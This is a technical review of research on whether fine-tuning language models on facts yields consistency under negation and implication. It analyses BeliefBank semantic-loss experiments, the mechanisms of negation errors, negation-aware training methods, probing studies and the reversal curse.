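The baseline performed badly when trained on antecedents alone, because about 90% of the training answers were "no". A model that cannot yet tell true statements from false ones minimises its loss by giving "yes" a probability of 0.1 on every question. This cuts the average loss from 0.693 (at a probability of 0.5) to 0.325, but the model then answers "no" every time because 0.1 is below 0.5. To reduce the loss further, it has to learn which questions have the answer "yes".

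The original Macaw answered most of the consequents correctly, with an F1 score of 0.90, so the training must have overridden correct answers. The original model may have had the opposite bias, toward affirming statements. When Kassner and colleagues tested Macaw without fine-tuning, it affirmed about 98% of the true statements, but only about 54% of the statements it affirmed were true, and the false ones included "a poodle is a bathroom".

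A shortage of facts did not cause the collapse. The 5% sample contains only about 54 facts, but the baseline trained on it scored 0.78 on consequents, compared with 0.01 after training on 796 antecedents. The score stayed high partly because the model trained so little. Calanzone and colleagues' settings suggest an effective batch size of 64, so 54 facts would give about one update per epoch and three in total. The model probably changed little, and it was slightly less accurate and no more consistent than the original.

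The 10% sample is better evidence that labelled consequents help. It contains about 107 facts, and the baseline trained on it beat the original model on every measure. The baseline was also slightly more accurate overall than the semantic-loss model, though a little less consistent. At 75% the two methods were equally consistent.

Calanzone and colleagues say the baseline can "cheat" when it has this much data, because it can learn the consequents directly instead of deriving them. This seems a little harsh, since none of the test entities appear in the training data. The model still has to apply what it learned about albatrosses and apes to eagles and poodles. A model with an F1 score of 0.97 should also break few rules, because correct answers obey every valid rule.

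The semantic loss therefore had its clearest advantage when the baseline had few or no labelled consequents. The Macaw experiment did not test negation.

### Llama 2: the headline result

For Llama 2 7B, Calanzone and colleagues trained the baseline on both antecedents and consequents. They trained three semantic-loss versions on antecedent facts: one with negation rules, one with implications, and one with both. They averaged the test scores over four prompt formats, with the labels "true/false", "yes/no", "correct/incorrect" and "right/wrong".

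| Model | Perplexity | F1 | Negation self-consistency | Implication, antecedents from the knowledge base | Implication self-consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original 7B model | 52 | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Original 7B model, solved examples in prompt | 52 | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.47 |
| Baseline | 117 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.76 |
| Semantic loss, negation only | 62 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
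| Semantic loss, implication only | 67 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Semantic loss, both | 62 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

*Perplexity* is the exponential of the average cross-entropy per token, so lower perplexity means better predictions. On Wikipedia text, the baseline's perplexity is more than twice the original model's, which suggests that the training damaged its general ability to predict text.

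The baseline was less accurate than the original model and much less consistent under negation. Its implication self-consistency rose from 0.45 to 0.76, but this is probably not a real improvement. When the knowledge base supplied the antecedents, so that the model could not raise its score by affirming only a few, the baseline scored 0.42, slightly below the original model's 0.45. A model that denied everything would score about 0.35.

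The original model showed the same pattern when asked to answer "right" or "wrong". Its F1 score was 0.03, which suggests that it affirmed almost no true statements, but its implication self-consistency was 0.67. The baseline and the semantic-loss model trained on both kinds of rule each scored 0.76 for self-consistency, though their F1 scores were 0.21 and 0.75.

The baseline and the original model both have F1 scores below the 0.44 that always answering "true" seems to get. This is therefore a comparison of two models that perform very badly on the test, not a case of a model learning the facts and then contradicting them.

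### Did the Llama baseline learn its training facts?

Testing whether factual training produces consistency requires a model that has learned the facts, but Calanzone and colleagues found that the Llama baseline had an F1 score of only 0.14 on the training set. It did best with the "true/false" format, scoring 0.37, and scored 0.05 with "yes/no". The implication-only model scored between 0.99 and 1.00 on the same facts in every format.

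(The Macaw baseline trained on antecedents alone also scored 0.14 on the whole training set, but that figure includes consequents it had not trained on. On the antecedents themselves it scored 0.46, about the same as the original model's 0.47, so it had not learned its training facts well either.)

It is unlikely that cross-entropy is unable to teach these facts. Macaw learned them with the same loss, scoring 0.97 on both the training and test sets after training on 75% of the facts. The semantic loss for implications is also closer to cross-entropy than the name suggests. Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities of "yes" for the antecedent and consequent. If the knowledge base records the antecedent as true, both statements must be true, and the loss is

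−log(p₁p₂) = −log p₁ − log p₂

This is ordinary cross-entropy on two questions with the answer "yes". If the antecedent is false, the rule allows either answer for the consequent, so the loss is −log(1 − p₁), which is cross-entropy on the antecedent alone. Calanzone and colleagues describe the first case as a special kind of cross-entropy.

The implication-only model was therefore trained on much the same objective as the baseline, except that the rules supplied the consequents. The semantic-loss model's training included the answers to the consequents of true antecedents, while the baseline's did not. For Macaw trained on antecedents, this probably explains much of the difference between 0.01 and 0.98 on consequents.

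The Llama baseline did have labelled consequents, so missing data cannot explain its failure. There are at least two other possible causes, one of which is the balance of answers. Calanzone and colleagues do not mention rebalancing "yes" and "no" for the baseline, and the rules add "yes" answers. If 10% of the rules have true antecedents and all consequents are positive, every 100 rules give 20 "yes" targets and 90 "no" targets, which raises the share of "yes" from 10% to 18%.

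The baseline may also have received less training than the semantic-loss models. With a batch size of 64, five epochs over 1,072 facts come to about 85 updates, while five epochs over the 14,005 rules would come to about 1,100, or about thirteen times as many. These are estimates, because Calanzone and colleagues do not give the number of updates.

### Prompt formats and missing answers

The results also depend heavily on the prompt format. The table compares the baseline with the original model on the test set:

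| Labels | F1, baseline | F1, original | Negation, baseline | Negation, original | Implication self-consistency, baseline | Implication self-consistency, original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true/false | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.11 | 0.41 | 0.82 | 0.30 |
| yes/no | 0.11 | 0.37 | 0.03 | 0.43 | 0.80 | 0.29 |
| correct/incorrect | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.45 | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| right/wrong | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.76 | 0.67 |

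The baseline's scores in the last row appear to be a mistake. Each is the mean of the three scores above it, to two decimal places. The same is true of the four other consistency and summary scores in the published tables. Perhaps there was no result for this format and the average was used instead.

This affects the headline comparison, because the original model's average includes its very poor result with "right/wrong". On the three formats with separate results for both models, F1 falls from 0.34 (rather than 0.27) to 0.21 after training, and negation self-consistency falls from 0.43 to 0.10. On the training set, the baseline's F1 with "right/wrong" was 0.02. If it scored the same on the test set, its average F1 would be about 0.16.

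An earlier version of the paper, *Logically Consistent Language Models* (2024), averaged only two formats, and its figures match the "true/false" and "yes/no" rows. In that version, F1 fell from 0.39 for the original model to 0.25 for the baseline, and negation consistency fell from 0.42 to 0.07. So the drop in negation consistency does not depend on the doubtful row. The earlier version also gives the original model's perplexity as 62 instead of 52, which would make the increase after training a little smaller.

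It also mentions that any output without a recognisable truth label counted as a negative answer, so the scoring does not distinguish a denial from an irrelevant output. If the baseline gave invalid answers to both a statement and its negation, the scoring would record two denials and therefore a contradiction. The baseline's high perplexity makes this a real possibility. Without a count of invalid answers, we cannot tell how many of its apparent contradictions were genuine.

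Differences in wording may also explain why the original Macaw-Large has different F1 scores in different papers. Kassner and colleagues measured 0.69, Mitchell and colleagues 0.83, and Calanzone and colleagues 0.81, on nearly the same set of facts. These gaps are as large as some of the differences between training methods, and the BeliefBank comparisons of those methods have no error bars.

### Accurate answers with almost no negation consistency

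The implication-only version of Llama 2 is better evidence that factual accuracy does not produce negation consistency. It scored 0.98 on F1 but only 0.01 on negation consistency, and both scores were nearly the same in all four formats. It must have given the same answer to a statement and its negation about 99% of the time. Since it answered almost all the plain statements correctly, it must have got almost all the negated ones wrong.

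The earlier version of the paper attributes this to the training data, which contained no negated facts. The model could answer every training question by recognising the entity and the property, without learning what "not" does. This matches the toy model, in which the probabilities of a statement and its negation rise together. The implication loss reduces to cross-entropy on the recorded antecedents and derived consequents, so a well-trained baseline would probably behave similarly on the same data.

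The negation-only version had the opposite problem. With the labels "yes" and "no", it scored 1.00 on negation and 0.44 on F1. It seems to have affirmed every plain statement and denied every negated one, which is the third strategy in the table of constant answers. With "correct/incorrect" and "right/wrong", both scores fell to almost zero. Training on both kinds of rule gave much more balanced results, with negation scores between 0.76 and 0.91 and F1 scores between 0.73 and 0.80, depending on the format.

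### A cleaner test on another task

Li and colleagues had tested whether cross-entropy training on labels alone leads to consistency, using models that had clearly learned their task. They fine-tuned BERT, an older language model, to judge whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. They also fine-tuned some of the baselines a second time to make the comparison with their logical losses fair.

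Li and colleagues found that using all the labeled training data instead of 5% of it barely made the baseline more consistent. The violation rate for the rule about swapped sentences fell from 62% to 60% of the cases where the rule applied, and the rate for rules that link three sentences stayed at 15%. A second round of fine-tuning on the full data left both rates almost unchanged.

High accuracy did not guarantee consistency either. Li and colleagues tested a BERT model that had an F-score of about 90% on the standard test. In 46% of the cases where it judged that one sentence entailed a second and that the second contradicted a third, it failed to judge that the first contradicted the third. These cases were new, unlabeled combinations of sentences, so high accuracy on the original test did not limit the model's errors on them.

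The task differs from answering factual questions, and its sentences are harder to judge than "an eagle is a bird". But the experiment avoids the main problem with the Llama baseline, because the models had learned what they were trained to do.

### What a fair run of the baseline would need

A fair run on BeliefBank would first train the baseline until it answers nearly all its training questions correctly, with a separate validation set to decide when to stop. The baseline should get as many updates as the semantic-loss model, or at least train on as many questions. Otherwise the comparison may only measure how long each model trained.

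A developer would also need to correct for the imbalance between answers, either by repeating the true statements or by giving each "yes" answer nine times the weight of a "no". A model with no information would then minimise its loss by giving "yes" a probability of 0.5, so it would gain nothing from denying everything. Alternatively, the developer could keep the original data and choose the cut-off between "true" and "false" on the validation set. If that restored the F1 score, the model must have kept the distinction between true and false statements and only become too reluctant to answer "yes".

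The baseline should have the same information as the method it is compared with. Its training data should therefore include the consequents derived from the implication rules, written as ordinary questions and answers, and negated questions with the opposite answers. When an antecedent is known to be true, even the combined semantic loss reduces to cross-entropy on questions about the antecedent, the consequent and their negations. When the antecedent is false, the consequent may be true or false, but the loss still requires the model to give opposite answers to the consequent and its negation. This is the only case in which the loss adds something that fixed labels cannot express.

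Finally, the test should cover every prompt format over several training runs and report how often each model answers "true", "false" or neither. Reporting "neither" matters most for negation, because two invalid answers currently look like a contradiction.

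## Why do models get negated statements wrong, and does fine-tuning help?

Models often get negated statements wrong even when they answer the versions without "not" correctly, because the word changes their answers too little. Fine-tuning can correct this if the training data contain negated questions in enough different forms. Fine-tuning only on facts stated without negation doesn't correct the problem, and it can leave a model's answers almost unaffected by negation.

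### Early tests

Language models of the late 2010s tended to complete a sentence and its negation the same way. In *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, Kassner and Schütze (2019) added words such as "not" to the fill-in-the-blank sentences that Petroni and colleagues had used. BERT completed both "Birds can …" and "Birds cannot …" with "fly". Across five models, the rankings of candidate words for a sentence and its negation usually correlated above 0.85.

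They then trained BERT from scratch on invented sentences, half of them negated, about 200 subjects. For example, the data could include both "x is good" and "x is not bad" for the same subject. For 30% of the subjects, they held out either the plain or the negated sentences for testing. The model filled in the missing word correctly in 90% of the training sentences but only 20% of the test sentences. After they fine-tuned it to label sentences true or false, it labeled every test sentence correctly.

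The labels probably made the difference. Each false sentence was a true one with "not" added or removed, so a model that ignored "not" could do no better than guess. *Language models are not naysayers* (2023) also notes that fine-tuning on instructions reduced later models' insensitivity to negation.

### Repeated answers in current models

The old failure is still common when a negated question is open-ended. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) paired questions from six benchmarks on facts, logical reasoning and images with versions containing "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means". For example, "What is the capital of Spain?" became "What is not the capital of Spain?", for which any other city is an acceptable answer. They removed 17% of the pairs for faults such as ambiguity, leaving 105,048.

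They then looked only at cases where a model had answered the original question correctly, and counted how often it gave the same answer to the negated one:

| Model | Repeated the original answer | New answers of the right kind |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.4% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.7% | 95.3% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 47.1% | 96.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.0% | 95.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 52.6% | 96.8% |
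| OLMo 3 7B | 54.0% | 93.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 60.9% | 94.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.1% | 87.2% |

When the models did change their answer, they nearly always replaced a city with a city or a person with a person.

People rarely ask questions like these, such as what is not the capital of Spain, so a model might reasonably treat the "not" as a mistake. The figures may therefore overstate how often models get negation wrong in ordinary use.

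### Why confidence makes it worse

The more confident models were in their answer to the original statement, the more often they repeated it for the negated one. This is surprising, since a model that is confident Madrid is the capital of Spain should easily be able to name a place that isn't.

Yoon and colleagues examined the models' internal workings, mainly in Gemma 3 12B, and found that negation has three effects. Some attention heads (the separate units of an attention layer) attend less to "Spain", which weakens the retrieval of "Madrid". Other heads attend more to "the capital of", which keeps the answer a city. A group of neurons in the feed-forward layers also promotes favoured cities, such as Paris. None of these effects involves identifying Madrid as the answer and then excluding it.

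If negating a question shifts the model's scores by an amount that does not grow with its confidence, the model will keep its original answer when it is confident enough. Suppose "Madrid" leads "Paris" by 2 on the plain question, and negation shifts the scores by 3 in favor of "Paris". "Paris" then wins by 1. If "Madrid" had led by 5, it would still lead by 2 after the shift.

The model's favoured alternative can be the very answer it has to avoid, because the alternative depends on the kind of answer and not on which answer is ruled out. A model that favours Paris, for example, will do badly on "What is not the capital of France?". In 42 of 44 model-benchmark combinations, the model changed its answer less often when its original answer was also its most common answer to negated questions.

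Interventions inside Gemma 3 12B support part of this account. In one attention head, the share of attention on words like "Spain" fell from 36.3% to 8.6% when the model changed its answer, but only from 38.1% to 17.2% when it repeated its answer. Yoon and colleagues took 606 cases of repetition and doubled the effect of negation on 256 neurons, after which the model still repeated its answer in 58.6% of them. Strengthening the suppression in five attention heads as well reduced this only to 57.6%.

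The link to confidence is less certain. If the models failed because they retrieved the original answer more strongly, the attention paths that retrieve it should have supported it more when the models failed. Yoon and colleagues found no sign of this in any of the four models they tested.

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, give a different explanation. They tested six base models (pre-trained only) on sentences such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a …". Adding the negation moved the scores in the right direction in at least 95% of cases, yet the models preferred the correct answer in only 45–58%. Zhou and colleagues attribute the errors to attention in the later layers, which promotes words associated with "amphibian", such as "frog", whether or not the sentence is negated. Switching off attention from a certain layer onwards raised accuracy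 to 64–69%. They chose the best layer for each model using the same sentences they used to measure accuracy, so these gains may be somewhat inflated.

They also found that the models mainly represent what the negated phrase means, such as "solid" or "liquid" for "not gas", and rely less on suppressing the original idea. Their account may differ from Yoon and colleagues' partly because the tests differ. "Not an amphibian" names what the model has to exclude, whereas "not the capital of Spain" requires it to recall Madrid first. In both studies, models responded to negation, but often not enough to change their answer.

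### Training a model to change its answer

Yoon and colleagues propose a training method that demands a larger correction when the model was more confident. It is called Adaptive Logit Inversion Training (ALiT). For each pair of questions, they take the scores that the untrained model gives to possible first tokens of the answer and exaggerate the effect of negation:

target scores = plain scores + β (negated scores − plain scores)

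With β = 1, the target is what the model already does. β is set to the smallest value, from 1 up to a limit of 20, that puts another token ahead of the original answer by as much as the original answer led on the plain question.

Suppose "Madrid" scores 10 and "Paris" scores 6 on the plain question, and they score 8 and 7 on the negated question, so the model still answers "Madrid". With β = 2.67, the target scores become 4.67 and 8.67, which turns the lead of 4 for "Madrid" on the plain question into a lead of 4 for "Paris". Training then moves the model's probabilities on the negated question towards this target.

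The experiment compared ALiT with supervised fine-tuning on the same 14,951 pairs of questions from PopQA, a set of factual questions. In supervised fine-tuning, the target for each negated question was the answer to another question of the same type. "What is not the capital of Spain?" might have the target "Lima" in one epoch and "Oslo" in the next. The comparison also included *unlikelihood training*, which only lowers the probability of the original answer, and *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains the model to prefer the alternative to the original. All four methods added a KL penalty for changing the answers to plain questions, so the supervised fine-tuning differed slightly from the standard method.

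The table gives results for Gemma 3 12B in per cent. Variety is 100 minus the percentage of answers that match the most common one, averaged over groups of similar questions.

| Method | Changed, PopQA | Variety, PopQA | Changed, other five benchmarks | Right kind, other five | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 58.1 | 90.9 | 46.9 | 96.6 | 78.0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 96.8 | 8.0 | 86.5 | 99.1 | 77.0 |
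| ALiT | 96.6 | 86.5 | 85.0 | 97.6 | 77.7 |
| Unlikelihood training | 99.9 | 75.2 | 89.4 | 57.7 | 78.0 |
| DPO | 100.0 | 73.6 | 99.2 | 52.6 | 77.4 |

Supervised fine-tuning did slightly better than ALiT on how often the answer changed, and its effect carried over to benchmarks outside the training data. But its variety score was 8.0, which means that one answer made up 92% of the responses to each type of question, on average. Unlikelihood training and DPO often produced answers of the wrong kind.

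The cross-entropy loss may explain the lack of variety. The targets for each type of question were drawn at random from many possible answers, so the loss is lowest when all of those answers have similar probabilities. If the model always gives the most probable answer, a city that is only slightly more probable than the others will be the answer almost every time.

This creates a new error whenever that city is the one to avoid. On questions where the original answer matched the model's most common answer under negation, supervised fine-tuning lowered the share of changed answers from 34.2% to 18.8%. On the other questions, it raised the share from 53.2% to 94.8%. Yoon and colleagues report that ALiT improved both groups, to 40.2% and 67.1%. Both figures are below the 85.0% and 96.6% in the main results, so they cannot average to either one and may come from a different run. Fine-tuning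 clearly did harm on the matching questions, but it is unclear how large ALiT's advantage was there.

### Missing knowledge or unused knowledge?

A model could fail on "The city of Bokaro is not in China" because it hasn't learned where Bokaro is, or because it has learned the fact but doesn't use it correctly. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, tried to separate these possibilities by comparing models' answers with their internal states. The study used a *probe*, a simple classifier trained on those states to tell true statements from false ones. The test set had 748 pairs of negated statements about cities, with one true and one false statement in each pair.

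Laubrock scored both the probes and the answers with d′, a measure of how well they separate true statements from false ones. It is 0 at chance, negative if false statements tend to rank above true ones, and at most 4.54 on this test.

| Model | Probe, base model | Answers, base model | Answers after supervised fine-tuning | Answers, final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 4.54 | −0.88 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
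| Gemma 3 4B | 4.54 | 0.06 | – | 3.46 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 4.54 | 0.80 | 3.36 | 3.10 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.54 | 1.97 | – | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 4.54 | 4.54 | 3.77 | 3.80 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 | – | 4.54 |

In more familiar terms, if we pick one true and one false statement at random, the OLMo 2 base model leaned more towards "true" for the true one about 71% of the time. For the Apertus base model the figure was only 27%. Supervised fine-tuning raised these to about 99% and nearly 100%. (The Gemma base models seldom gave either of the permitted answers, so their scores are less reliable.)

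Lack of knowledge cannot explain the failures of OLMo 2 and Apertus, because both base models judged the plain versions of the statements almost perfectly and the probes classified the negated versions perfectly. However, the probe results don't show that the models combined their knowledge with the negation. Every statement in this set contains "not", so a probe can identify the false ones just by detecting which cities and countries belong together.

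In a test without this weakness, Laubrock trained a probe on plain statements and applied it to negated ones. In the OLMo 2 and Apertus base models, this probe tended to label the negated statements the wrong way round, with scores of −1.28 and −1.43. It seems to have tracked whether the city and country matched, regardless of the word "not". After fine-tuning, its scores were +0.69 and +3.05. The base models clearly encoded the facts, but they may not have computed whether the negated statements were true.

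*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) describes a similar change across a model's layers. In the early layers, the main pattern that separates true from false plain statements gives the opposite result for negated ones. By the middle layers, the main pattern is one that works for both. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) hypothesizes that whether a probe carries over to negated statements depends more on the model than on the probe. The differences between Laubrock's models fit this hypothesis.

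To find where the improvement from fine-tuning came from, Laubrock copied internal states from the fine-tuned models into the base models. In OLMo 2, copying the states for the words of the statement at layer 12 of 32 transferred 82% of the improvement. In Apertus, copying those states transferred at most 23% at any layer, while copying the states for the words after the statement transferred 96% at layer 10. Fine-tuning therefore changed how OLMo 2 represents a negated statement, but in Apertus it mostly changed what the model does after reading one.

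Fine-tuning helped much less where the models lacked knowledge. On plain statements about a wide range of facts, the OLMo 2 base model scored 1.79, already close to its probe's 2.15, and the final model scored 1.84. This agrees with Gekhman and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning mainly helps a model use what it already knows.

### What the training data have to contain

The fine-tuning that repaired OLMo 2 and Apertus used general conversations, not a knowledge base. Laubrock found 2,685 requests to judge whether a statement was true among the 939,344 conversations in OLMo 2's data. The Apertus data had roughly 2,300 such requests, many of them about mathematical statements with negations. These examples may have caused the repair, but other tasks that require careful reading could also have contributed.

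Laubrock tested the influence of training data more directly on another task, identifying whether a person or an AI wrote a German text. Adding about 2,000 correctly labelled news texts to 20,000 ordinary conversations raised OLMo 2's score on new news texts from −0.30 to 4.28. The same training lowered its score on short chat messages from 0.04 to −0.58, because the signs of AI writing in news are misleading in chats. A small amount of data can therefore change how a model uses what it has learned, but the change may lead to wrong answers on a different kind of text.

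Fine-tuning on a knowledge base of plain facts doesn't teach a model to use "not". García-Ferrero, Altuna and colleagues (2023), in *This is not a Dataset*, tested the effect of leaving negation out of the fine-tuning data. They generated 381,300 true and false sentences from WordNet, a database of relations between English words, and about two-thirds of the sentences contained a negation. They fine-tuned Vicuna 13B, a chat version of LLaMA, on different parts of the data and tested it only on word relations that were not in the training data.

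The table covers two forms of negation. *Clausal* negation applies to the whole clause, as in "Kissing is not commonly done by engineers". *Sub-clausal* negation applies to only part of it, as in "Bricks are made of clay in no context".

| Training sentences | Accuracy, plain | Accuracy, clausal negation | Accuracy, sub-clausal negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain only | 95.7% | 6.1% | 6.8% |
| Negated only | 4.5% | 96.1% | 95.8% |
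| Plain and clausal | 95.8% | 96.1% | 34.6% |
| Plain and sub-clausal | 96.0% | 95.1% | 95.7% |
| All | 95.5% | 96.0% | 95.7% |

The model trained only on plain sentences must have given nearly the same answers for a sentence and its negation, which we would expect if the two sentences share most of their features. This may also help explain the baseline's negation score of 0.10 on BeliefBank, although that model had not learned its training facts either.

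Before this training, Vicuna responded to negation by calling almost every negated sentence false, so it was right on 85% of the negated sentences built from real relations and 3% of those built from invented ones. Training on plain sentences replaced this crude rule with another. *MAQA* (2023) describes the same effect in a model that answers questions about sound recordings. After fine-tuning on plain questions, the model scored about 80% on plain questions and about 20% on their negations.

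Fine-tuning can repair negation in one model and break it in another, even when both have the facts they need, because the effect depends on the training data. General conversation data include cases where ignoring "not" leads to the wrong answer, so taking account of it lowers the loss. A knowledge base of plain facts has no such cases, so fine-tuning on it does not train the model to take account of "not".

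### New facts and new wordings

Models apply what they learn about negation well to new facts. After training on all sentence types, García-Ferrero and colleagues' model was about 96% accurate on negated sentences about new word relations. Supervised fine-tuning on PopQA also made Gemma change its answers more often on five other benchmarks.

Fine-tuned models have mixed results on wordings they weren't trained on. In the table above, a model trained on plain sentences and clausal negation got only 34.6% of sub-clausal sentences right, which is worse than guessing. Training with sub-clausal negation, however, gave 95.1% accuracy on clausal sentences. García-Ferrero and colleagues also trained a separate model on each of their 11 sentence patterns, and none did well on all the others.

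Sentences about opposites were a particular problem. In most patterns, an affirmative sentence that links two related words is true and its negation is false, but the reverse holds for opposites. For example, "Expenditure and income are the same thing in no context" is true. A model that has learned to answer "false" whenever related words appear with a negation will get this wrong.

More varied training data seems to help. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) reports that the diversity of negation patterns matters more than the number of examples, and that training on more examples improves negation scores but somewhat reduces general ability. Small differences in wording can still affect recent models. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that accuracy differs greatly depending on whether the same negation is written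 as a prefix or as the word "not".

A high score on a negation benchmark is weak evidence of a general ability to handle negation if the model was trained on that benchmark. *Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (2026) notes that models score close to the maximum on two such benchmarks after fine-tuning on the benchmarks' own training data. For those two, the study fine-tuned its models on a general dataset instead.

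### Several negations at once

Recent models handle a single negation in a yes/no question well, but they do worse when a question combines several. For *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, Gu and Chen (2026) wrote 350 groups of questions, each with a base question and four reformulations whose correct answers follow from it. A model counts as consistent on a group only if it answers all five questions correctly.

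GPT-5.4, with its reasoning mode off, answered 98.9% of the base questions correctly. In 98.6% of groups, it correctly answered both the base question and a version that reverses the answer, usually by adding one "not". But on the 50 groups about nested negation, it was consistent only 50% of the time. One question in these groups negates the statement that cats are mammals three times, so the correct answer is "no".

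The measure is strict. If each of the 25 inconsistent groups contained just one mistake, GPT-5.4 would still have answered 90% of the individual questions correctly. The sample is also small, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

Turning on the reasoning mode raised consistency on nested negation to 94% without any further training. Asking for step-by-step reasoning in the prompt did not change GPT-5.4's overall consistency. However, the reasoning mode lowered consistency on questions about "all" and "some" from 92% to 20%. On those 250 questions, the model wrongly answered "Cannot be determined" 119 times with the mode on and 5 times with it off.

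## Do the consequences of trained facts follow?

A model that has learned a fact can still get its consequences wrong, even when no negation is involved. Models trained on a fact stated in one direction almost always fail to recall it in the other. They can make some one-step deductions correctly, but they seldom correctly answer questions that require combining two newly learned facts. They usually do much better when the same facts are in the prompt, and often when they can write out intermediate steps before answering.

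### The reversed fact

A knowledge base normally contains each fact in only one direction. It may include "Who founded Science of Mind?", with the answer "Ernest Holmes", but not "What did Ernest Holmes found?".

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model trained on a fact stated in one order also learns it in the reverse order. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on sentences about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". The name always came first for 30 of the celebrities, and the description always came first for another 30. Each fact appeared in 30 paraphrases.

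| Order in training | Accuracy, same order | Accuracy, reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50.0% is partly due to the scoring, because a description is harder to match exactly than a name. The failure in the reverse direction was complete, and the largest model, given a description, assigned the correct name no higher a probability than a random name from the training data. Training on a third group of celebrities, with sentences in both orders, could have taught the model that such facts are reversible, but it did not help.

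Putting the facts into question-answer form did not help either. Berglund and colleagues trained Llama-1 models on instructions to answer specific questions with specific answers. The models later answered more than 80% of the questions correctly when the instruction mentioned the question before the answer, but fewer than 7% when it mentioned the answer first.

The evidence from real facts is less direct, because the contents of the pre-training data are unknown. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent in 79% of queries, but given the parent's name, it could identify the celebrity only 33% of the time. Later experiments found the same failure in two newer models, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash, after fine-tuning.

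### Why the loss leaves the reverse unchanged

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, proved that cross-entropy training produces this failure in a simple *bilinear* model. The model reads one token x and predicts the next token y. Each token has a fixed vector, and the score of y after x is

s(y | x) = xᵀ Θ y

where Θ is a matrix of trainable weights. The model turns the scores into probabilities in the usual way.

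The easiest case is one where each token's vector has a 1 in its own position and zeros elsewhere. If x is token i and y is token j, the score of y after x is the matrix entry Θᵢⱼ, and the score of x after y is the mirror entry Θⱼᵢ. A gradient step on the pair (x, y) with learning rate η makes these changes:

ΔΘᵢⱼ = η(1 − p(y | x))
ΔΘᵢₖ = −η p(k | x) for every other token k

All of them are in row i, but the answer to the reversed question depends on row j, which does not change. In the one-step influence formula, a fact and its reverse have no overlap here, unlike a fact and its negation, which overlap too much.

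The theorem covers random vectors that are nearly at right angles to each other. The training data contain many pairs in both directions and one pair, (x₁, y₁), in a single direction. Let L be the training loss and R the loss on the missing reverse, both of which change over training time t. For any small positive ε, if the vectors have enough dimensions, then with high probability

R(t)/R(0) ≥ (L(t)/L(0))^ε

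at every point in training. For example, let ε be 0.01 and suppose the model starts by giving each of 1,000 tokens the same probability, so that R(0) is 6.91. When training has made L a thousand times smaller, R is still at least 93% of its starting value. The probability of the correct reversed answer has risen from 0.001 to at most 0.0016.

The training loss can therefore come arbitrarily close to zero while the reversal loss stays high, even though the model has seen every other pair in both directions. Zhu and colleagues also proved a version of this result for a one-layer transformer, under some simplifying assumptions, and found the same pattern in a 24-layer network. That network learned 140 pairs in both directions but did no better than chance on the directions missing from training for another 60.

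A loss that treated both directions alike would avoid the problem, but a model trained with it on "John is tall" would also learn to produce "tall is John".

### Word order or missing logic?

A model could fail on reversed facts because it does not know that "son" is the inverse of "father", or because it can recall names only in the order it learned them. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separates these explanations. Suppose the training text contains "A is the father of B". The question "Who is the son of A?" requires the inverse relation, but A still comes before B. The question "Who is the father of B?" uses the original relation but reverses the order of the names.

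One study trained GPT-2-style models from scratch on paragraphs about invented people, then fine-tuned them on questions and answers. The training paragraphs included both directions of every relationship. The pre-training data also contained 500 test paragraphs that gave only one direction. With 2,000 training samples, the models inferred more than 95% of the missing inverse and symmetric facts when the question kept the names in their original order, but accuracy was far lower when the order changed.

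Zhu and colleagues attribute the gap to word order because it was about as large for symmetric relations such as "friend". If A is a friend of B, then B is a friend of A, so the model cannot fail by confusing a word with its inverse. The gap almost disappeared for facts about jobs, which the training text stated in both orders ("A's job is chef" and "chef is the job of A"). A diffusion language model, which does not generate text from left to right, recalled facts about people about equally well in both directions.

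This is good evidence that word order matters, and it fits the bilinear theorem, since training on "A is the father of B" changes the row for A. It is weaker evidence that the models had learned the logic of "father" and "son". A model that just associates A with the name that follows it could also answer "Who is the son of A?", at least if the text links A to few other people.

A second test supports this doubt. Zhu and colleagues gave the models prompts about people who were not in the training data, such as "A is the father of B. B is the son of", and checked whether they completed the sentence correctly. With 2,000 samples, the models that did well on stored facts scored close to 0%. The ability appeared suddenly as the data grew, and with 10,000 samples accuracy was 95% for inverse relations and 97% for symmetric ones.

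The data also had to be varied. When each of the 10,000 samples appeared in only one wording instead of ten, accuracy was 13.5% for inverse relations and 18.7% for symmetric ones. Pre-trained GPT-2 needed even more samples, perhaps because the invented text was so unlike its earlier training data:

| Training samples | Inverse relations | Symmetric relations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0% | 8.0% |
| 10,000 | 20.2% | 23.4% |
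| 20,000 | 35.3% | 37.3% |
| 30,000 | 37.5% | 38.3% |
| 50,000 | 98.9% | 99.3% |

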